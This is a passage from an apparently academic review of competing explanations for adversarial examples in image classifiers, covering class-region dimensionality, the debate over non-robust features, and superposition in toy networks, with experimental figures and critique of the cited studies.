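In their explanation, a region with so many dimensions fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it. They illustrated this with a toy region, a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

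(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid is flat, each of which contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second covers the remaining directions and is zero if the ellipsoid reaches far enough.

In their simulation, the half-axes ranged evenly from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is 3,052/6, or about 509, almost the same as between two random points. With d = 3,060, the first term falls to 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, for a total of 13. The formula underestimates the squared distance here because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Salvatore and colleagues gave about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, which matches an exact calculation. Even 50 is far more than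 an attacker can cover, since changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3.

### Eighteen networks

If the account is right, networks with lower-dimensional class regions should be harder to attack. To test this, Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under attack. More robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, although they had not been trained to have them. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, still far above the 10 for natural images. A smaller comparison on ImageNet showed the same trend.

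The search had to move further from random noise to reach regions of lower dimension, with the squared distance rising from almost zero to about 600. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer. In one network that correctly classified 71% of images under attack, the horse, dog and deer regions had participation ratios between 80 and 140.

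The correlation fits the account, but it doesn't show that high dimension makes networks fragile. Adversarial training might produce both robustness and low-dimensional regions without one causing the other. Researchers could test the account directly by lowering the regions' dimension some other way and checking whether attacks become harder.

The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. In a fragile network, the search reaches the region after changing the noise only slightly, so the samples keep the noise's high dimension. In a robust network, the search has to change the noise much more. Robustness could therefore lower the measured dimension even if the regions were equally high-dimensional.

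The threshold of 0.9 adds another difference, because robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. For robust networks, the search therefore has to find images that they classify with unusually high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement from natural images and got similar results, but this check supports only the distance results, not the dimension results.

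Dimension is also a poor measure of size. If all the samples moved ten times closer to their average, the participation ratio would stay the same. In the toy formula, a full-dimensional ellipsoid with R = 1 has a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far away as a 20-dimensional one. The comparison with people is uneven too, because natural photographs of cats are only some of the images a person would confidently call a cat. A cat photograph with faint noise in every pixel still shows a cat, and such noise can vary in all 3,072 directions.

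A different method also finds that class regions have very many dimensions, but it doesn't support the link between lower dimension and robustness. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) cut random flat slices through the input space and searched each slice for an input that the network would assign to a chosen class. The more dimensions a region has, the fewer a slice usually needs to meet it, just as a random line in three dimensions usually meets a plane but misses another line. They too found regions of more than 3,000 dimensions on CIFAR-10, but the networks that coped better with random noise and image corruption had higher-dimensional regions. Neither noise nor corruption involves an attacker, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other, but together they show that lower dimension doesn't mean more robustness of every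 kind.

Salvatore and colleagues also argued that the rival accounts are incomplete. They wrote that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz and colleagues found some on it. This objection holds if the off-manifold account has to cover every adversarial example. Defenders of that account can reply that on-manifold attacks are ordinary errors that usually take larger changes to the input, so they need no special explanation.

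Salvatore and colleagues objected to the non-robust features account on the grounds that accepting such features gives up on making machine vision work like human vision. That may be a reason to want different networks, but it isn't evidence about why current ones fail. They also made an empirical objection, that robust networks compress the whole class region rather than merely ignoring particular features. This counts against the account only if a network that stopped using non-robust features would still have a high-dimensional class region, which they did not test.

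## Experiments that alter the training data: the dispute over non-robust features

Measurements on a trained classifier can't easily separate the cause of its vulnerability from other effects of its training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead changed the training images, trained new networks on them and tested what those networks had learned. They used the results to argue for the non-robust features account.

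### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function f that turns an input into a number, whether or not a network computes it. They scale every feature to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. A feature is γ-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

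E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

Suppose that one input value is always 1 in one class and −1 in the other, while another is always 0.01 in the first class and −0.01 in the second. Multiplying the small value by 100 gives both features a usefulness of 1. If an attacker can change each value by 0.02, the large value has a robust usefulness of 0.98, but the small value has a robust usefulness of 1 − 100 × 0.02, or −1. Ordinary training rewards any feature that correlates with the label, so it does not favor the large value.

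If real classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on non-robust features, a network trained on images without those features should resist attack, and a network trained on images in which only those features match the labels should still classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues built datasets to test both predictions.

### Filtering out the non-robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They treated the values in its last hidden layer as the features it uses. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, until it produced nearly the same values in that layer as the original. They then gave the new image the original's label. Because the starting image was chosen at random, whatever else remained of it had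 no connection with that label and could not help a new network learn to predict it.

A network trained in the ordinary way on this "robust dataset" classified 85.4% of normal test images correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could change each image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.25. After ordinary training on the original images, the figures were 95.3% and 4.5%. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. A network trained on the resulting dataset scored 87.7% on normal images but only 0.8% under attack, so the procedure doesn't produce robustness by itself.

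The experiment shows that ordinary training doesn't have to produce a fragile network, and that the training data affect how fragile the network is. It is less conclusive about why training on the original images produces fragile networks, because the new images carry over information from an adversarially trained network. That network was also far more robust, with 82.5% accuracy under the same attack.

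The gap widens under larger perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a limit on the change to each colour value. A network trained on the robust dataset still got 42.2% right at a limit of 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They argued that non-robust features had come back, because a robust feature can contain many non-robust ones and a new network trained in the ordinary way can learn those.

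### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The better-known experiment tests the other prediction. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, then used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to alter every training image so that the classifier would assign it to a chosen target class. They labelled each altered image with its target class, trained a new network on only these images, and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

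They made two versions of this dataset. In the random-label version, they drew each target class at random. In the fixed-shift version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat had the label "deer" and every dog the label "frog". The perturbations are too small to see, so the labels look wrong to a person.

If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, a new network might learn to detect those quirks, but they would not help it classify ordinary test images. The visible content wouldn't help either. With random labels, the visible content is unrelated to the label, so the network should be right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing among ten classes. With the fixed shift, a network that learned from the visible content would call test cats deer and score close to zero.

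The new networks did much better than that, both on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet that Ilyas and colleagues had grouped into nine kinds of animal:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed-shift labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

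The 43.7% is the most informative figure, because the visible content of every training image pointed to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues found that the same network gave the shifted answer, such as "deer" for a cat, only 16.2% of the time, so it had learned more from the invisible perturbations than from the visible animals and vehicles.

They then rebuilt the fixed-shift dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations seldom change such a network's predictions, so the perturbations in the rebuilt dataset should contain few features of the target class. A new network trained on these images classified only 5.8% of test images correctly and predicted the shifted label for 65.5%. Relabelling alone therefore doesn't produce the effect, which depends on what the perturbations contain.

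Ilyas and colleagues took the result as evidence against boundary tilting, at least where it attributes adversarial examples to overfitting. If the perturbations had exploited accidental patterns in the training set, a new network trained on the perturbed images would not have learned to classify new images.

Ilyas and colleagues also used non-robust features to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features, an attack on those features should fool all of them. The researchers trained five network architectures on a fixed-shift dataset made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this dataset. The account predicts this pattern, although five architectures are a small sample and a general similarity to the ResNet-50 might explain both results.

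### Could the signal have another source?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper as an experiment in public debate. The paper's six authors replied to each comment in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the relabelling results with their own code. The dispute was therefore about how to interpret those results.

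Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrated the problem with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label. But if an attack then shifts the feature by 0.1 towards the target class, images labelled "cat" will have values of 1.1 or −0.9, and images labelled "dog" 0.9 or −1.1. The average is now 0.1 for "cat" and −0.1 for "dog", and a network could learn the visible difference between cats and dogs from this small bias.

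To measure the leakage, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on the random-label dataset using only those features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the result for the ImageNet subset, and the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. Leakage therefore explains a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests, although guessing would give 10%. Goh called 23.5% a weak lower bound because non-linear robust features might reveal more leakage.

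In reply, Engstrom and colleagues pointed to the fixed-shift dataset, which they had designed partly with this problem in mind. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the same attack leaves the feature at 0.9 for images labelled "dog" and −0.9 for those labelled "cat", so the feature still points to the wrong answer. Goh's own test supported them. The robust features gave only 6.81% accuracy on the fixed-shift dataset, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%.

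Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, accepted that the new networks learned something but proposed that they learned it from the first classifier, as in distillation, where a new network learns to imitate an existing one from its outputs. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 63.1% test accuracy, ran it on the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy.

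In another experiment, Wallace trained a network on handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels recognized 91% of real digits. Wallace concluded that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of distillation.

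Engstrom and colleagues replied that distillation of features was their hypothesis. A new network can only do well by imitating the first one's features if those features work on ordinary images. They gave the example of a classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so calls a horse on grass a frog. A new network trained on that label can learn the same association, which is often correct.

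The two experiments also differ in where information about the first classifier could come from. In Wallace's dataset, the labels reveal which images that classifier confuses. In the fixed-shift dataset, the true class alone determines the label, so any such information must have come through the pixels. Wallace's results show that a model can learn from wrong labels in more than one way, but they don't show that the perturbations carried no useful information.

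Wallace's two-dimensional example is harder to dismiss. Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, so there was no general pattern to learn, and trained a small network to fit them. A new network trained on adversarial versions of these points, with the wrong labels, still classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. This suggests that adversarial examples can transmit a network's decision boundary even if it reflects no general pattern in the data. But the attack could move each coordinate by 0.12, which is more than the typical distance between neighbouring points, so the perturbations were not small in the sense that matters for images.

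### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, asked whether all adversarial examples contain such a signal. PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, so an attack that turns a dog into a plane may also add some of what planes have in common, such as blue. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks, f₁ to f₁₀, and looked for a perturbed image x′ that minimized

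L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t is the target class and y is the correct class. The attack has to make f predict t while the other ten networks still predict y.

With a limit of 8/255 on each colour value, this attack fooled f on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary PGD, which succeeded on 99.6%. But only 0.8% of the attacks transferred to a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then used both kinds of attack to build fixed-shift datasets and trained new networks on them:

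| Attack used to make the fixed-shift dataset | Correct answers on test images | Shifted answers on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues: PGD on an ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues: PGD on an adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran: PGD on an ordinary network | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran: non-transferring attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations were larger than those of Ilyas and colleagues, so the relevant comparison is between his own two results, 23.7% and 2.5%. A network trained on the non-transferring attacks learned to give the visible content the wrong labels and learned almost nothing else.

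One possible objection is that Nakkiran's formula might strengthen the features of the original class as well as leaving out those of the target class, because it requires the ten other networks to keep classifying the image correctly. In a fixed-shift dataset, stronger original features would push a new network towards the shifted answers. Crawford and colleagues later tried the same kind of attack with random labels, which have no connection to the original class. The new network reached 11.3% accuracy, close to chance, so the attacks do seem to lack a usable signal.

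Nakkiran also built a classification problem that has no non-robust features by any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule still separates the two classes when each pixel changes by up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these "adversarial squares" until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped the network's prediction for almost every test image.

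The same network had been robust after one epoch. To fit the wrong labels, it later had to use the pixel noise to tell apart otherwise identical images, which made its output change sharply over tiny distances. The vulnerability depended on both the wrong labels and the pixel noise. Tanay and Griffin had found something similar with a linear classifier in their black-and-white problem. Overfitting can therefore be enough to cause vulnerability, although it doesn't explain the relabelling results.

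### From "not bugs" to "not only bugs"

Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's examples but denied having meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset alone is responsible for them. In the paper's introduction they had called vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalize, whereas in the reply they wrote only that it "can arise from" flipping such features. This claim is much weaker than the paper's title suggests, but it keeps the practical conclusion that removing bugs such as overfitting would not be enough to make networks robust.

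They also argued that one of Nakkiran's results supported their explanation. A new network learns nothing from training on attacks that hardly transfer, as one would expect if shared features cause transfer. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their comparison of five architectures, it fitted the trend.

The definition of a non-robust feature fared worse. Nakkiran called it vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed how easily they arise. For a linear feature with weights a, robust usefulness is

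E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖* / s

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum before scaling and ‖a‖* measures how far a perturbation of size 1 can move that sum. Goh mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture is still useful, but the fragile part makes the second term large, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature.

Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is an example of this. In the earlier example, the score is the first coordinate, which separates the classes, plus 100 times the second, which is always 0. The score's usefulness is 1, but its robust usefulness is 1 − 0.02 × 101, or about −1, if an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.02. The definition therefore includes a rival explanation it was meant to exclude.

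The experiment can still distinguish the two, as Engstrom and colleagues pointed out for Goh's mixtures. An attack on the tilted classifier would mostly alter the second coordinate. A linear classifier trained on the relabelled data would then fail on the test data, whether it learned from that coordinate, which is always 0 in the test data, or from the first, which would have the wrong labels in training. Goh and Engstrom's group agreed that there was still no definition precise enough to capture this difference.

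The remaining two comments dealt less with the cause of adversarial examples. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that non-robust features are a special case of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial correlations that fail when the data change. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study more than tiny perturbations, but noted that most had regarded fragility, including sensitivity to noise, as a defect that better models would not have.

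Reiichiro Nakano found that adversarially trained networks are better at style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. VGG, an older network, was already known to do this well without adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues measured VGG's first few layers and found them almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained network.

### Features that only some training methods use

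Another challenge concerned the meaning of "useful". Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a truly useful feature should help under many ways of training, not just when a network learns to predict labels. They compared supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognize altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise.

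Li and colleagues used four training methods, three of them without labels. They trained networks with each method on a robust and a non-robust dataset, both made by the filtering procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. For the methods without labels, they then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned. They divided each method's test accuracy by its accuracy with natural images, and took the lowest of the four ratios for each dataset as the score. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust features 0.307, although the two had been almost equally useful in the supervised tests of Ilyas and colleagues. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

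This conclusion is partly a matter of definition. Ilyas and colleagues had claimed that these features predict the label, and a shortcut that works on new test images does that. The test also favours visible content. In the non-robust dataset, each image still looks like the randomly chosen one it started from, and training without labels does little to make a method preserve a faint signal about something else. These methods can therefore score low even when the signal is present.

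Their transfer results bear more on the original account. Attacks transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same architecture. If non-robust features belonged purely to the data, any network that learned from those images should be vulnerable to the same attacks. A network's training task evidently affects which non-robust features it uses, as Engstrom and colleagues had allowed when they denied that the dataset was solely responsible.

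Newer papers still use the distinction between robust and non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies it to medical scans and counts a feature as non-robust only if a small perturbation makes it correlate with another class. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can do harm even without an attacker, based on a set of unmodified test images that robust models classify better than standard models do.

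### Why perturbations carry a signal

A linear classifier with two classes shows how the random-label experiment can work. Suppose that the first classifier has a weight vector of length 1, w, and that the attack moves each image x by a distance ε towards its target label t, which is +1 or −1. The attacked image is x + εtw. A new linear classifier that starts with all its weights at zero takes its first training step in the direction of

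average of t · (x + εtw) = (average of t · x) + εw

because t² is always 1. With random labels, the average of t · x shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows, while εw stays the same. Each perturbation is tiny, but they all push the new classifier in the same direction, towards the weights of the old one.

This argument doesn't explain the fixed-shift result. In that experiment the visible content is consistently linked to the wrong label, so the average of t · x stays large and points the wrong way. For a small ε, this average would outweigh the perturbations, at least in the first step.

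In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) analysed networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the training images are all at right angles to one another, which real photographs are not. Under that assumption, even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalize from them. The new network's decision boundary matches that of a network trained on ordinary data, except in certain regions.

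Later that year, the same researchers dropped the restriction on the data in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024). They proved that wide enough networks make the same predictions whether they are trained on mislabelled adversarial examples or on clean, correctly labelled images.

The theorems help explain the relabelling results, but they also make them less specific to natural images. If wide networks can learn from perturbations whatever the data, the relabelling experiments can succeed even if photographs contain no special class of brittle patterns. In the linear example, the new classifier recovers w even if w classifies poorly, so it does well on test images only if the old classifier did. Wallace's reading and that of Ilyas and colleagues are then nearly equivalent, since the perturbation carries what the first network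 learned, and what it learned works on new images. On the superposition account, which Gorton and Lewis favour, interference between stored features could let a perturbation carry this information.

### How much of the vulnerability comes from features?

The relabelling experiment showed that ordinary attacks on image classifiers can carry a signal that generalizes, but it didn't measure how many successful attacks depend on that signal. To estimate this, Crawford and colleagues trained four copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier from different random starts. They measured how much an attack on the original changed the average output of the copies, and divided this by the typical difference in that output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had really changed class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, and Crawford and colleagues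 call such attacks "adversarial bugs".

At a budget of 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Exploiting bugs therefore seems to require smaller changes, while PGD mostly alters features once the budget is large enough.

The score relies on the assumption that attacks transfer between copies of a network because the copies share features. The copies could also share other weaknesses, such as decision boundaries that tilt along the same low-variance directions, and the score would count those as features too.

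Crawford and colleagues' experiments with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly, provide better evidence that there are two separate weaknesses. The method nearly eliminated the clearest bugs: at 1/255, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.01 fell from 23.1% to 0.5%. But the average ℓ2 change an attacker needed to alter the features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. If the two weaknesses were the same, it would be hard to explain why the method nearly removed one and left the other unchanged.

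The 0.2% at 8/255 describes only the attacks PGD finds, so it doesn't mean that features explain nearly all of the vulnerability at that budget. Nakkiran fooled a smaller network on 98.6% of images, using the same budget and dataset, with attacks that hardly transferred. An attacker could probably use either weakness on most images, and a defence that removed only the non-robust features would leave the other open. The share of the vulnerability that features explain therefore depends on the size of the perturbation and on how the attacker searches for it.

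## Controlled toy networks: the superposition explanation of adversarial examples

Researchers have tested the superposition account mainly on toy networks, because it is hard to observe how a trained image classifier stores its features. Toy networks are small enough to analyse completely, and they learn from artificial data whose features the researchers choose. In this work, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations, whether or not a small perturbation can reverse it.

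### How interference adds up

Suppose that a layer represents feature i by a direction vᵢ of length 1, and that the feature is active with strength aᵢ. The layer's activation vector h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read how strongly feature j is present, the network projects h onto vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The result is the feature's own activation plus interference from every other active feature, weighted by how much that other feature's direction overlaps with vⱼ. Directions at right angles don't overlap, but a layer can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A network that stores more features than that will therefore have some interference.

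Interference does little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Suppose that feature j has an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with each of 900 others, and that the network treats it as present when its readout exceeds 0.5. An ordinary input activates four of the others with strength 1, so the interference is at most 0.4, which is below the threshold. An attacker changes all 900 by 0.007, raising those with positive overlaps and lowering those with negative ones. This adds 900 × 0.1 × 0.007, or 0.63, to the readout, and the network detects a feature that isn't there. The change has an ℓ2 length of 0.21, about a tenth of the original input's.

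As in the linear explanation, many tiny changes add up because they all push the output the same way. Superposition offers a reason why an output would depend slightly on so many irrelevant inputs. It also fits the off-manifold account, because natural inputs rarely activate features in the combinations an attacker needs.

### The first toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to squeeze n feature values through a smaller number of hidden units, m, and then reconstruct them:

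h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. In the training data, each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Without the ReLU, superposition never helps, and the network keeps only the m most important features. With the ReLU and sparse features, the network stored more than m, because the ReLU and a negative bias b can remove small amounts of interference. It often started with antipodal pairs, in which two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

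The weights that reconstruct the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …) without superposition and something like (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …) with it. An attacker can use each of the small entries. More training data would not remove these entries, because superposition is the best solution to this task even with unlimited data, so this explanation differs from those based on overfitting.

Elhage and colleagues attacked these networks with perturbations up to a tenth as long as the average input. For very sparse data, the ReLUs output zero about 99% of the time, which left little gradient for finding attacks by gradient descent, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers were still "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition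 matters in practice, since other compelling theories explain adversarial examples without it. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as long as the input.

### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis extended this into a test in both directions. They trained 30 copies of the toy network, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units, on data in which each feature was active from all of the time down to a tenth of the time. They attacked each copy by adding a little noise and taking one gradient step. The sparser the features, the more of them the network stored and the more vulnerable it became, except for a dip where it arranged them in antipodal pairs. With the calculated attacks that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was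 about 0.99.

Gorton and Lewis's formula for features per dimension contains a mistake. The sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖², roughly counts the stored features, because each stored feature contributes about 1 and each dropped one about 0. Elhage and colleagues divided the number of hidden units by this sum to get dimensions per feature. Gorton and Lewis inverted the ratio but wrote it as ‖W‖²/n, having just defined n as the number of input features, which is 100. That ratio could hardly exceed 1, yet they treat values above 1 as the sign of superposition. Dividing by the 20 hidden units instead gives values up to about 5, which fits their results. The mistake is probably in the notation, since their background section uses n for the number of dimensions. It doesn't affect the trend, because either divisor is the same for all 30 networks.

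More seriously, changing sparsity changes the data as well as the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argued that this should make them underestimate superposition's effect on vulnerability, because sparse inputs activate fewer ReLUs for an attack to pass through. Their second experiment is a partial check, because it changes superposition but not the underlying data. They trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than the original networks.

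The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so something besides the number of stored features matters. Gorton and Lewis conjectured that some arrangements of overlapping directions are less vulnerable to attack than others. The experiment shows that adversarial training reduces superposition, but not that this reduction made the networks robust.

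In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) asked which features adversarial training removes. In one version of the same toy network, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, even at levels where an ordinary network kept all 100. Elimadi called the weak features non-robust and proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing such features, which leaves fewer to store.

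The set-up nearly guarantees the result, although this way of joining the two accounts is appealing. The attack could be up to a tenth as long as the average input, or about 0.9 for the sparsest data and more for the rest. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can overwhelm it, and storing it would help a network under attack very little. The toy model also has no labels for a non-robust feature to predict.

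### Looking for superposition in image classifiers

Nobody can make such a count in a real classifier, because its features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a large set of directions and reconstruct each of a layer's activation vectors from only a few of them. They trained the autoencoders on activations from ResNet18 image classifiers, some trained ordinarily and others trained adversarially with various budgets. When the autoencoders could use the same number of directions, they reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately.

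Densely packed features are harder to separate, so Gorton and Lewis inferred that these classifiers had less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but one possibility is that adversarial training makes activations vary in fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. A good score also doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values do nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

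Gorton and Lewis also used the autoencoders to examine the attacks themselves. In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary images activated 126 directions on average, and PGD attacks activated 351. An attack that worked through many overlaps would be expected to produce such an increase. But the one-step fast gradient sign attack activated only 128. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also need more directions to represent any unusual activation vector.

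Contrary evidence came from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but they measured how evenly the activation was spread over the directions:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the total activation. F is 10 if ten directions share the activation equally and close to 1 if one direction dominates. They called F the number of effective features and divided it by the number of neurons to measure superposition.

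Bereska and colleagues reasoned that if superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. But adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features on two-class problems, while lowering it by up to 60% on ten-class problems. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers. The increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. They concluded that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when capacity is short.

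The two ResNet results are compatible, because Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, a much harder task that should leave less spare capacity. It is also unclear how much can be inferred about overlap from an increase in F. As long as F is below the number of neurons, the features' directions could in principle all be at right angles to each other. Bereska and colleagues warned that the count depends on the autoencoder's settings and treated it as a stand-in for complexity. Their results weaken the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition, but they don't show whether overlaps make a network easy to attack.

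### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a toy classifier for a task whose correct answer can be calculated exactly. Each input value counts as evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers and computes k logits from them. After each attack, the researchers recalculated the totals and counted the attack as a success only if the network's answer had changed but the correct answer had not. This avoids judging by eye whether an altered image still shows the same thing.

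For an attack that moves an input from class s to class t, they proved that the best ℓ2 perturbation is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Here Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_c is the direction along which the network reads the evidence for class c. The trained networks wrote and read each class along nearly the same direction, so the attack changes the evidence for a third class c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s), which is that class's overlap with the target minus its overlap with the source. If the third class overlaps with neither, the attack does not change its evidence.

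PGD found almost exactly these perturbations. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random perturbations it was 0.

The match confirms that one can predict an attack from the overlaps between features, but not that the attack succeeds because of them. In a linear network, the predicted direction is the gradient of the target's logit minus the source's logit, and PGD follows a gradient. Any linear network should therefore pass this test, whether or not its features overlap.

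The experiments that change the overlaps are better evidence. When the bottleneck had one dimension for every class, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack:

| Width of the bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
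|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The 92.0% seems to conflict with the 1,000 failed attacks, possibly because the two measure different things. Accuracy can also drop because of the network's ordinary errors or because a perturbation changes the correct answer.

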